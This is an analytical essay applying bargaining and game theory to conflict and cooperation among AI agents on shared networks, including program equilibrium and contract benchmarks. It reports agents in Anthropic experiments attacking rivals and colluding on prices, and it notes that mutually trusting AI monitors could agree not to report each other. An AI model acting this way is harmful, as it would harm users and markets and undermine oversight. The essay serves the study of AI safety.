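Suppose A knows that p is 0.6 but not whether a fight would cost B 10 or 30. A makes one offer, which B accepts unless it would do better by fighting. B will accept 30 units in either case, leaving A with 70. If A offers 10, B accepts only if a fight would cost it 30. A then keeps 90, but if B fights, the fight is worth only 50 to A. The low offer is therefore better for A if A thinks the higher cost is more than 50% likely. If the likelihood is 60%, the low offer is worth 74 to A on average, and the agents fight 40% of the time.

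A learns nothing if B just says what a fight would cost it, because B would claim the lower cost, true or not, to get a better offer. To convince A that its cost is low, B must do something that it wouldn't do if a fight would cost it 30. States mobilise troops for this reason, and Fearon points out that such signals can work because they create a real risk of war.

Revealing a strength can also destroy it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better information about both armies. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't use this information in negotiations, because Russia had no reason to believe its claims and because explaining its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work. Similarly, if an AI agent proves its strength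 by describing a security flaw it has found on a server, its rival can fix the flaw.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects humans and AI systems of roughly equal power to disagree unusually often about who would win, because no such war has happened and scores on AI tests can't be converted into odds of victory. People may also assume that an AI system would never fight back. These reasons apply less to two AI agents on one network. Copies of one model can judge each other's skill by their own, and agents that often meet build up a record of past encounters. But an agent may not know whether its rival has administrator rights or a backup, which could matter more than skill.

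Agents may not fight even when one side has something to hide. In the example, whether A ends up in a fight depends on which kind of B it happens to meet. *War Is in the Error Term* makes this a general criticism of Fearon, treating his conditions as necessary for war but not sufficient. On this view, explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, a network operator might estimate how often agents will fight but could not predict individual fights.

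Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that hidden information explains long conflicts. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years, though the fighters usually understood each other's strength after the first few years. Better information can even make war more likely. By 1939, Britain was more certain of what Hitler wanted and went to war because it was unwilling to let him have it.

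### When a rival is about to get stronger

Powell focuses on commitment problems, in which both sides prefer a deal to fighting, but the deal fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

Suppose the resource yields 1 unit per period and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so owning it forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Each agent loses 1 unit by fighting, and the winner keeps the resource forever. A has a 70% chance of winning now, but B's user is about to move B to a stronger model, which will cut A's chance to 40%.

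If A fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. After the upgrade, a fight would be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3 to A, so B would have no reason to offer more than 3. Before the upgrade, B can give A at most the whole unit from the current period. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to A, which is less than 6, so A attacks.

Both agents would prefer a deal that gave A 0.7 units in every period. It would be worth 7 to A and 3 to B, compared with 6 and 2 for a fight. But once B has its upgrade, it can get 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 by fighting, so it would no longer settle for 3. A therefore attacks before the upgrade, even though B has done nothing wrong and both know exactly how strong the other is. Fearon stresses that the weakening side fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, and may not expect to be attacked.

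B's tough bargaining makes the problem worse but doesn't cause it. The figure of 3.7 assumes that B sets the terms after its upgrade, as the stronger side does in Fearon's model. Powell instead calculates the most that the stronger side could credibly promise. After the upgrade, B can guarantee itself 5, so it can credibly promise A at most the other 5. That raises the peaceful offer to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is still less than 6.

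In general, Powell finds that a fight is unavoidable if power shifts by more in one period than a fight would waste. Here a fight would waste 2, the combined costs. B can expect 2 from fighting now, while the 5 it could get next period is worth 4.5 now. B therefore gains 2.5 by waiting, which is more than the fight would waste.

Slower change can make peace possible. Suppose A's chance of winning falls from 70% to 60%, then 50%, then 40%, instead of dropping to 40% all at once. B can let A have everything for the first three periods and half from then on. At the start, this deal is worth about 6.4 to A, more than A would get by fighting, and neither agent gains by attacking later. B could also accept a weaker upgrade. If that upgrade left A with a 50% chance of winning, the most B could credibly promise A would again be worth about 6.4.

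Users switch to new models at different times, so agents on a shared network could easily face this problem. A grant of administrator rights could shift power just as suddenly. But an agent has this reason to attack only if it learns about the change in advance and expects to be around long afterward. If δ were 0.5, owning the resource forever would be worth 2, and A could expect only 0.4 from a fight. That is less than the single unit B can hand over immediately, so B could prevent the fight. Anthropic's server experiment kept the same model throughout each episode, so it can't show whether current agents attack ahead of a rival's upgrade.

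Goldstein applies the same argument to AI and humans. AI systems keep improving, so people can't rely on a bargain that an AI accepts while it is still weak. He considers sudden jumps in ability among the most dangerous changes and suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and preventing AI systems from improving themselves.

Some concessions themselves shift power between the two sides. Goldstein gives the example of an AI system that agrees to an off-switch, which weakens it in every later dispute. On a network, two agents might settle a quarrel by giving one of them control of all the logins, and the other would then have to trust it. Powell finds that such a concession makes a fight certain only if it changes the odds of winning a great deal. If a fight would destroy a fifth of the resource, the change must be at least 25 percentage points, even for very patient sides. Administrator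 rights could easily shift the odds that much, because an agent usually either has them or doesn't.

### Stakes that can't be split

Fearon takes indivisible stakes less seriously, because rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

Powell argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. In the first example, suppose A and B can't split the resource but agree to draw lots, with a 60% chance for A. On average, A gets 60 and B gets 40, each 10 more than by fighting. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing, while a fight is still worth 50 to it, so it has a reason to ignore the result. B can see this in advance and may not agree to the draw.

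The agents that lost the language tournament in Anthropic's experiment accepted the result anyway, perhaps because they cared about more than getting their own version onto the server. The models can account for this, because for an agent that dislikes fighting, or doesn't much mind losing, the downside of fighting is large relative to what it could win.

### The fear of a first strike

An agent that prefers peace may still attack because it thinks its rival will. In this table, each agent's best outcome is mutual tolerance:

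| | B tolerates | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A tolerates** | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
| **A attacks** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks B will attack with probability q, A expects 6(1 − q) from tolerating and 5(1 − q) + 3q from attacking. Attacking is better once q exceeds 25%. At 30%, A expects 4.4 from attacking and 4.2 from tolerating. A false assumption of hostility, like the one in Anthropic's experiment, could raise q above 25% even if no rival wanted a fight.

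The economist Thomas Schelling suggested in 1960 that this fear can reinforce itself, which he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". A may attack because it thinks B might, and B might attack only because it is worried about A. Suppose 10% of the agents on a network always attack, another 20% attack if they think the risk of being attacked is at least 10%, and the rest have the payoffs in the table. If the agents know these shares, the second group attacks because of the first. That raises the risk to 30%, which is enough to make the rest attack too, though only 10% of the agents would have attacked without this fear.

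The chain reaction happens only if some agents are hostile or many believe that some are. According to Fearon, Powell argued in 1989 that it doesn't arise between rational opponents. Fearon thinks two states in this position could easily solve the problem by talking, since both want the same outcome.

Talking may not be enough to prevent a fight. In the table, an agent that has already decided to attack gets 5 if its rival tolerates it and 3 if its rival attacks too, so it also gains by promising peace, and its rival can't tell from the promise whether it will be kept. Promises can still help two agents that would attack only out of fear, because each will keep its promise if it expects the other to do the same.

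A promise is even less credible when each side would do better by striking first than if both held back. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer most to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight.

A first-strike advantage can shrink or eliminate the range of splits that prevent a fight. In the earlier example of a resource worth 100, suppose A wins 65% of the time if it attacks first and 55% if B does. A now needs at least 55 units to hold off and B needs at least 35, so the range of workable splits shrinks from 20 units to 10. If A's chances are 75% and 45% instead, A needs 65 and B needs 45. These total more than 100, so no split will keep both from attacking. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because an agent that holds off gives its rival the chance to attack first.

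Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first causes many wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in that advantage, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks the advantage more often worsens other problems by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep.

AI agents may face a much larger first-strike advantage than states do. Two agents with administrator rights on one machine can each lock the other out with a few commands. If whichever acts first wins 95% of the time, and fighting sets each agent back 10 units whether it wins or loses, each needs at least 85 of the 100 units to hold off. An even split would be safe only if each expected fighting to set it back at least 45 units. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents attacked first and made peace later. One would expect that order if agents fear being attacked first and don't particularly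 want to keep what they gain by attacking.

Similar reasoning affects how destructive a fight becomes. Goldstein notes that warring states often observe limits, such as sparing civilians or not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. In his example, a side limits its attacks only if it thinks its opponent is at least 50% likely to do so too. He worries that humans and AI systems are too different to find such limits, since an AI may have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return. Two AI agents would find limits more easily, since both have files and backups that the other could leave alone.

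### When an agent wants its rival to lose

So far, each agent has cared only about its own payoff, but some goals give an agent a reason to harm its rival. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. A purely spiteful agent wants only to make another agent do as badly as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its rival forever than accept any settlement except its favourite. In either case, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

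Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, but milder versions also make deals harder to reach. In the example with the resource worth 100, suppose A dislikes each unit that B gets as much as it likes a unit of its own. Even a fair deal has a drawback for A, because it spares B the losses of a fight. A now needs at least 60 units, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 50–70 to 60–70. If B feels the same way about A, only the split of 60 to 40 is left, and even a tiny disagreement about the odds of winning could start a fight.

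An agent can act this way without malice. If its user tells it to finish ahead of a competitor, a job the competitor loses is as useful as a job the agent gains. Clifton warns that training could have the same effect if it favours agents that do best relative to others, because an agent then gains by giving up some of its own score to lower a rival's by more. One remedy Clifton proposes is to identify and remove such training conditions. A preference for risk is also dangerous, because it makes the gamble of a fight more attractive than a guaranteed share.

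### Could more capable agents avoid these fights?

Most of these fights happen because agents can't prove what they know or commit to a deal. Advanced AI systems might be able to do both. Clifton suggests that they could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. By inspecting a copy, a rival could learn how much the copy's owner would lose in a fight, and a successor would not break the deal when one side grew stronger.

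Being able to prove private information is sometimes enough to make agents reveal it. Suppose an agent's losses from a fight are equally likely to be 10, 20 or 30, and rivals make better offers to agents with lower losses. If nobody proves anything, rivals assume the average of 20, so an agent with losses of 10 gains by proving it. Rivals then know that a silent agent's losses are 20 or 30 and assume 25, so an agent with losses of 20 proves it too. Rivals can then infer that any agent still silent has losses of 30. Economists call this process unravelling.

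Unravelling fails when the proof would expose a weakness, as with the agent that has found a security flaw. Clifton proposes sharing such information only under conditions that protect the agent revealing it, which requires binding promises.

Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable systems might fight. They might learn to start destructive conflicts before they learn to build trustworthy successors. They might know how to become more transparent but fall behind their rivals if they spend time on it. And some systems may be so complex that nobody can summarise how willing they are to fight, or check that they have revealed everything. The first two reasons apply mainly to the early stages of AGI development, but the third could last.

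Binding promises can cause fights too. If A commits to accepting no less than 60 units without knowing that B has done the same, their demands add up to 120 and neither can back down. Being better at keeping promises doesn't help with this kind of commitment race. Clifton also warns that partial progress could make matters worse, because an agent that can commit more credibly may also make and carry out more threats.

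Clifton's argument is theoretical and concerns systems more advanced than today's, but the worry about abilities arriving in the wrong order already applies to agents on shared networks. An agent with administrator rights can shut out a rival in seconds. It usually can't let the rival inspect its model, and even if it could, nobody can yet reliably read a large model's intentions from its inner workings. It also can't promise much about its future behavior, because its user may change its instructions or replace its model the next day.

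## Can agents make promises that others have reason to believe?

When people have little reason to trust each other's promises, they can rely on courts, deposits and reputations. A software agent can also show its rival the code that determines what it will do, or give the rival a copy of itself to test. Or it can give control of the disputed resource to a program that will carry out the deal even if either agent later tries to back out.

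### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to choose its move. Each program receives the other's source code before choosing. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium.

In the request-limit game, two agents finish 3 jobs each if both keep to their half of the limit, and 1 each if both flood. Suppose both submit a program called CliqueBot, which compares the other program's text with its own. It keeps to its half if the texts are identical and floods otherwise.

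The two texts match, so both agents finish 3 jobs. If A switches to a program that always floods, the texts no longer match, so B's program floods too and A finishes 1. B's program also floods against any other program A hands in, which leaves A with at most 1 finished job, so A has no reason to switch. This works even if the agents meet only once. Flooding is still the better reply to any fixed move, but B's move now depends on A's program.

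Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for program equilibria, so unfair deals can be equilibria here, as they can in repeated games. A and B could, for example, submit programs that give A an average of 4 jobs and B 1.5. Readable code makes a deal believable, but the agents still have to bargain over which deal to make.

CliqueBot is also very fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that if someone else writes a slightly different version, the two versions will defect against each other. An extra space could be enough to cause this. Agents from two developers would almost never have identical code, even if both developers wanted them to cooperate.

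### Searching for a proof

A more robust program bases its choice on what the other program will do, however that program is written. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, proposed using mathematical logic to do this. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call their version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". DUPOC searches all proofs up to a set length and cooperates if it finds one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise, it defects. No rival can exploit DUPOC, provided its proof system proves only true statements.

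Two DUPOCs cooperate with each other if the permitted proofs are long enough. This is hard to predict, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to require an endless chain of proofs about proofs. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty members what the two programs would do, around 95% guessed that both proof searches would fail and both programs would defect.

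Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, explains why both programs cooperate. If a proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs cooperate". If X had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make X true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code alone. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that X has a short enough proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

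The theorem's proof uses a sentence that refers to itself: "If this sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate." Suppose the sentence has a proof. The system can then also prove that the sentence has a proof, and the two proofs together give a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, both programs cooperate. This is the sentence itself, so the reasoning has proved it, and the programs do cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of the same result.

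The same logic can work against programs that look friendlier. Critch and colleagues also describe CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, because for them "both defect" is the self-fulfilling statement. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that, for one specific proof system, a CUPOD also loses to a DUPOC. The two programs are mirror images, so one must cooperate while the other defects, and DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects, so CUPOD is the one exploited.

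Programs that search for proofs can cooperate without having the same text or even being written in the same programming language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), a longer version of the work by LaVictoire and colleagues, shows this for a program called FairBot, which works like DUPOC. From a selfish point of view, FairBot misses a chance to exploit programs that would cooperate no matter what, because it cooperates with them too. The paper's PrudentBot also checks whether the other program would defect against a constant defector. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

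Searching blindly for a proof is slow because the time needed grows exponentially with the proof's length. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs can search in any order, and that if both try the right proof first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An agent could also send its rival the proof, which is much quicker to check than to find. But the agent needs code that others can analyse, because a DUPOC defects against any program it can't analyse, even a cooperative one.

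### Simulating the other program

A program could also simulate the other program and copy whatever it does. But if both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, without end, and neither reaches a decision. The ε-grounded program in Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 paper *Robust program equilibrium* avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability ε (epsilon). Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies its move.

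With ε = 0.05, each level of simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so two such programs need about 20 levels on average. The last level cooperates and every level above it copies that choice, so both programs cooperate. Such a program would cooperate with an agent that always floods only 5% of the time, and that agent would average 1.2 jobs instead of 3. An agent that floods only some of the time would also average fewer than 3 jobs, as long as ε is at most one third.

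Because the program has a small chance of cooperating unconditionally, a rival can occasionally exploit it, which can't happen to DUPOC. But the simulating program needs only the ability to run the other program, not a proof system. Critch and colleagues note that Oesterheld considers simulation more efficient than proof, but they think a well-directed proof search could be faster still.

### Sharing a secret without losing it

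Credible promises can also help an agent reveal information it would otherwise have to hide, such as a security flaw that its rival could fix. Suppose such a flaw gives A its 60% chance of winning the fight in the earlier example, over a resource worth 100.

Clifton describes a solution called conditional disclosure, which he developed with DiGiovanni in 2022. B first commits to an agreement that includes a promise not to use what it learns against A. A then reveals the flaw, B checks that A's chance is 60%, and they draw lots with those odds. On average, A gets 60 units and B gets 40, compared with 50 and 30 from a fight. Clifton reports that agents able to disclose and commit in this way always have an equilibrium that wastes nothing.

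B might be able to learn A's chance of winning without learning about the flaw. Clifton suggests that copies of the agents could inspect one another and send back only the information needed for a deal, which here could be just the 60% figure. The copies would have to run on a machine that neither agent controls, since an agent that controlled it could read everything they found.

On a real network, the server's owner would want to know about the flaw too. An agreement that B won't fix it might suit both agents but leave the owner open to attack by outsiders.

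### Racing to commit

Agents that can make binding promises can also commit to unreasonable demands. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and each can demand either 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they split the remaining 20 equally. If both demand 60, they fight.

| | B demands 40 | B demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A demands 60** | 60, 40 | 10, 10 |

If A commits to 60 and B sees this in time, B's best reply is to demand 40, and vice versa, so each agent wants to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, called this the commitment races problem. If each agent picks a random moment in the same minute to commit to 60, and news of a commitment takes six seconds to arrive, then 19% of the time both commit before hearing of the other's commitment, and both end up with 10.

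A race to commit first rewards agents for committing before considering what their rival wants. It can even reward ignorance, because an agent that hasn't read its rival's messages has no reason to give way to them. Reading each other's code doesn't necessarily solve this. Each agent chooses its program before it sees the other's, so two programs that always demand 60 would still fight.

Clifton mainly replies that commitments can be conditional. An agent could commit to 60 unless its rival has made an incompatible commitment, in which case both move to a second round of bargaining, and to a third if the second fails. But if the agent gives in during the second round to a rival that refuses to bargain, rivals have a reason to refuse. The fallback has to leave a stubborn rival with no more than it would have got by being reasonable, as in Yudkowsky's proposal for agents with different ideas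 of fairness.

Clifton also suggests written guidance for the people who oversee AI systems on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to prevent. He wants early systems to bargain sensibly from the start, so that they don't lock in a disastrous commitment before anyone has thought it through. On today's networks, a user can usually cancel an agent's commitment, which makes a race to commit less dangerous but also makes the agent's useful promises less believable.

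### Making a clash less harmful

When agents can't avoid every clash, agreeing to make clashes less destructive can leave both worse off. In the table above, neither agent can gain by changing its behaviour if each demands 60 a quarter of the time. They then clash in about 6% of encounters and average 47.5 units each. Suppose they agree that a clash will leave each with 30 units instead of 10. Demanding 60 is now less risky, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour if each demands 60 half the time. They then clash in 25% of encounters, and their average falls to 45 units each.

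A safe Pareto improvement, an idea from Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids this. It changes how the agents play so that each does at least as well as before, whatever the outcome would have been without the change. Here, both agents would commit to bargaining as if a clash still left them with only 10. They would keep demanding 60 a quarter of the time, clashes would stay at 6%, and each agent would average 48.75. Neither needs to know in advance how often the other will demand 60.

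A designer can give an agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that the agent treats as seriously as its real goal. In Clifton's example, an AI system responds to a threat to simulate clouds as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. Suppose agent B usually gets concessions from agent A by threatening to delete A's files. If A takes the cloud threat equally seriously, B can get the same concessions by threatening to simulate clouds instead. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, B wastes some computing time, but A's files survive.

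B will use the harmless threat only if it works as well as the original and is no harder to carry out. If B suspects that A only pretends to care about clouds, B will go back to threatening the files. Clifton notes that safe Pareto improvements, at least in their original form, require agents that are very good at making commitments and revealing information. They also leave B as able to extort concessions as before, so the surrogate goal protects A only from the damage done when threats fail.

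### What language models do with readable code

For any of this to work, real agents would have to understand each other's code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 programs written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked language models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers hid the class names, which often give away the strategy, and still did so for 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

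These scores show that the model was following the logic of the code and not just recognising familiar labels. But it was wrong about roughly one program in eight, and the programs came from a public research library, so they weren't written to fool it. A rival with something to gain could write code that is harder to judge. Newer models are probably better at both reading such code and disguising it.

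Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play against each other. The agents played ten matches of ten rounds each, and after each match they could study the opponent's last program and write a new one. Some were told only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents scored little more than their opponents.

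Each program received its opponent's current code, as program equilibrium requires. The agents used this code most in the first match, and after that their programs relied much more on the opponent's past play. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards simple rules like tit-for-tat, which rely on ordinary retaliation and so work only if the players may meet again. The agents largely gave up the conditional promises that readable code makes possible even in a single encounter.

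The researchers used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the honest or the deceptive agents could take over. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take coins meant for the other player, the agents told only to maximize their score always won. Readable code therefore didn't guarantee that honest agents would spread.

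Duclaux and colleagues found more cooperation in a similar simulation with eight programs, including DUPOC. Every population that started from a random mix ended in full cooperation, and DUPOC was part of every fully cooperative equilibrium. The Kimi-K2 agents played without formal proofs, which may explain some of the difference. But the two studies also used different programs and games, so the comparison is only suggestive.

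### Contracts that enforce themselves

Wyse and colleagues tested the other main option, which is to have a program carry out the deal. In their July 2026 benchmark, CT-Bench, two copies of a model cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and give up one chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Each scores 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for every chip it has left.

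In the main version, a player could promise to pay for some of its partner's later steps, but nothing forced it to keep the promise. In another version, the players could negotiate a contract before the first move. A separate model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments, which both players had to approve. The game then moved the chips automatically, and a player that couldn't pay what it owed scored zero.

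| Model | Promised payments not made, no contract | Share of best joint score, no contract | Share of best joint score, code contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 52% | 82% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 66% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 72% | 88% |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 84% | 83% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 91% | 93% |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 97% | 96% |

Contracts raised the average joint score over 80 boards from 77% to 89% of the maximum, and the share of games in which both players reached the goal from 60% to 79%. Nearly all the improvement came from the three models that had done worst without contracts. Some players who failed to hand over promised chips may have run out of the right ones rather than chosen to break their promise.

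If contracts help because they make promises reliable, they should help less when players don't have to wait for each other. Wyse and colleagues also ran a version in which players exchanged chips immediately, where the same type of contract raised the joint score only from 81% to 84%. That supports the explanation, though most models played each board only once.

Contracts in ordinary language did no better than having no contract, with a joint score of 75%. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with an ordinary-language contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a code contract. Both types of contract covered about the same number of squares, slightly too few to reach the goal. But players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer of the extra deals they still needed, often because they thought the contract was enough. Misreadings don't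 explain the difference, because the model that interpreted the contracts made 3 errors in 1,155 approved moves.

When only one player needed help, a code contract raised the weaker player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Because the contract made promises of payment reliable, the stronger player could have charged for its help, but it rarely managed to. Enforcement in this game was free and nearly perfect, and neither player could switch it off. The study therefore measures the value of reliable promises, but doesn't show that agents on a real network could make them.

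### Can one agent check another's weights?

Program equilibrium depends on being able to tell from a player's code what it will do. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are billions of numbers, and nobody knows how to prove from them that the model will keep to its half of a request limit. Getting better at writing proofs would not be enough to solve this. AI agents built on Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of computer-checked mathematics behind the results of Duclaux and colleagues in about two months, but those proofs concern very short programs. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains before the theory applies to large neural networks, and they hope research into models' inner workings will help.

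Checking whether two models are identical is much easier. Agents could compare fingerprints, which are short codes that change if any number in a model's weight file changes. This would be CliqueBot for neural networks, but the three agents in Anthropic's server experiment would have passed the check even though their instructions set them against each other. A useful check would also have to cover the instructions, memory and tools, and show that the agent is actually running the files it presents.

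An agent could also test a copy of its rival. If the copy keeps to its half in each of 300 independent trials, the agent can be about 95% confident that the rival would flood less than 1% of the time under the same conditions. But the copy may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can deter cheating only if real situations look just like the tests.

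An agent might also pass an inspection and then replace its weights or instructions. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game without inspection. In the request-limit game, this means that both agents flood.

Imperfect inspection can still help. Suppose A shows B a cooperative program and then swaps it for one that floods, and B notices in time with probability d. A finishes 1 job if B notices and 5 if not, for an average of 5 − 4d. If d is more than 50%, that is less than the 3 jobs A would finish by cooperating. In simulations, Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs could get about which of eight programs they faced. Cooperation was stable with 7% to 14% of the full information when programs were willing to cooperate with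 any program they judged at least 50% likely to deserve it. Programs that cooperated only when certain needed all of the information. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an unresolved question about the lengths of certain proofs.

Duclaux and colleagues see this as a warning, because developers sometimes rely on AI systems to check one another. If those systems can learn enough about each other to trust promises between them, they may also be able to agree not to report each other.

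An enforcing program avoids much of the difficulty with weights, because it only has to control the resource. Suppose a short program manages the request limit and holds a deposit worth 3 jobs from each agent, which the agent loses if it floods. An agent that floods alone then gets 2 jobs, when it would have got 3 by keeping to its half. Flooding back against a flooder leaves it 2 jobs down, when keeping to its half would have left it at 0. Each agent does better by keeping to its half whatever the other does, and neither has to know anything about the other's weights. If the program catches only one flood in four, the deposit has to be worth more than 8 jobs for this to hold.

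The agents would still have to trust whoever controls that program. It would be short enough for them to read, and perhaps to prove things about, but an agent with administrator rights could rewrite it or shut it down after the other had paid its deposit. The deposit also covers only what the program can detect, so an agent that kept to its half of the request limit could still delete its rival's files without losing its deposit.

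## When do some agents join forces against others?

When two agents can rely on each other's promises, a third may be worse off, because the two can agree to exclude it and divide its share. Whether they form such a coalition depends partly on how they expect to treat each other once the third agent is gone.

### Which coalitions hold together

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this problem for societies where no institution can enforce a political deal. Each member has a fixed amount of power. In the simplest version, a group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else. Some of the winners may then hold more than half of the remaining power, which would let them eliminate the rest. A group is therefore stable only if no smaller stable group within it holds more than half of its power.

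Under this definition, a single agent is always stable, but two agents with unequal power never are, because the stronger one holds more than half of the total power and can eliminate the other.

Suppose three agents control 3, 4 and 5 machines on a network, and the side with more machines always wins a fight. Any two of them hold more than half of the 12 machines and could eliminate the third. But if the agent with 4 machines helped the agent with 5 eliminate the agent with 3, the agent with 5 would then eliminate its partner. The weaker member of every pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three survive.

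Now a fourth agent arrives with 10 machines, bringing the total to 22, so a group needs more than 11 to win. The first three agents have 12 between them and already form a stable group, so they eliminate the newcomer without having to fear each other afterwards. The newcomer is the strongest agent on the network, but it can't win any of the others over, because it would hold more than half of the machines in any group it formed with one or two of them.

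| Machines controlled by each agent | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 |
| 3, 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 3, 4, 8 | 8 |

With 13 machines, the newcomer would hold more than half of the total and could eliminate the other three agents by itself. It would also survive if it permanently gave up all but 2 of its machines before the others acted. In that case, several groups of three could win and stay together. If survivors divide the network in proportion to their power, each of the three weakest agents gets its largest share by joining the other two, so they eliminate the agent with 5 machines. An agent that can't become strong enough to beat all the others may therefore be safer if it is weak.

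The last row of the table shows that coexistence can be fragile. The agents with 3, 4 and 5 machines are safe from each other until the strongest gets 3 more, perhaps because its user pays for an upgrade. It then holds 8 of the 15 machines, so it no longer needs an ally against the other two.

Copies of one model on similar machines would have nearly equal power. If their power differs only slightly, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A group of four, five or six is unstable because three of its members always hold more than half of its power, which no three members of a group of seven do. Of ten such agents, the seven weakest would eliminate the three strongest.

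### What the model assumes

These results depend mainly on the assumption that agents can break their promises. If the agents with 4 and 5 machines could make an unbreakable promise to spare each other, they would eliminate the agent with 3, raising their shares of the network from 33% and 42% to 44% and 56%. The agent with 10 machines could use such a promise to save itself, for instance by guaranteeing the agent with 5 half of everything in return for its help. Deposits and self-enforcing contracts can therefore make a network more dangerous for any agent that isn't a party to them.

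The agents must also care about the future. Suppose the agent with 4 machines joins the agent with 5, gets 44% of the network for one period and is then eliminated. That is better than 33% forever if its discount factor δ is below 0.25. If its partner waited three periods before eliminating it, the alliance would be worthwhile at any δ below about 0.63. Agents with short tasks might form alliances that patient agents would avoid.

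The model also assumes that every agent knows how strong the others are, the stronger side always wins, fighting wastes nothing, and eliminated agents never come back. These assumptions may not hold on a real network, and power may not add up in the way the model requires. If one agent with administrator rights can lock out all the others in seconds, they gain little by joining forces. Anthropic's server experiment was closer to that situation, and Anthropic doesn't mention any case of two agents joining forces against the third. The model fits better where agents need to combine something to win, such as votes or computing power.

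### Cartels

Agents can also join forces against outsiders without eliminating anyone, as sellers do when they form a cartel to keep prices high.

Economists often study price competition with the Bertrand model, in which several sellers offer the same product and customers buy from the cheapest. Suppose four sellers each pay 10 per item, charge 14 and split 100 customers equally, so each makes a profit of 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all 100 customers and makes 399. The others have the same incentive, so in a single round the price falls to about 10. Over many rounds, the threat of a price war can keep n sellers charging the high price if δ, the value they place on next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.88 for eight.

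Anthropic put between three and eight agents in such a game. All of them paid the same wholesale prices, and each was trying to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they began to collude in round 1, when one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which agents would serve which customers. By round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

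Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is much weaker than the explicit price floors in the other version. Sellers with identical costs can also end up with identical prices when they compete hard, because competition pushes prices towards cost. The profit margin would show whether the agents were colluding or competing, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

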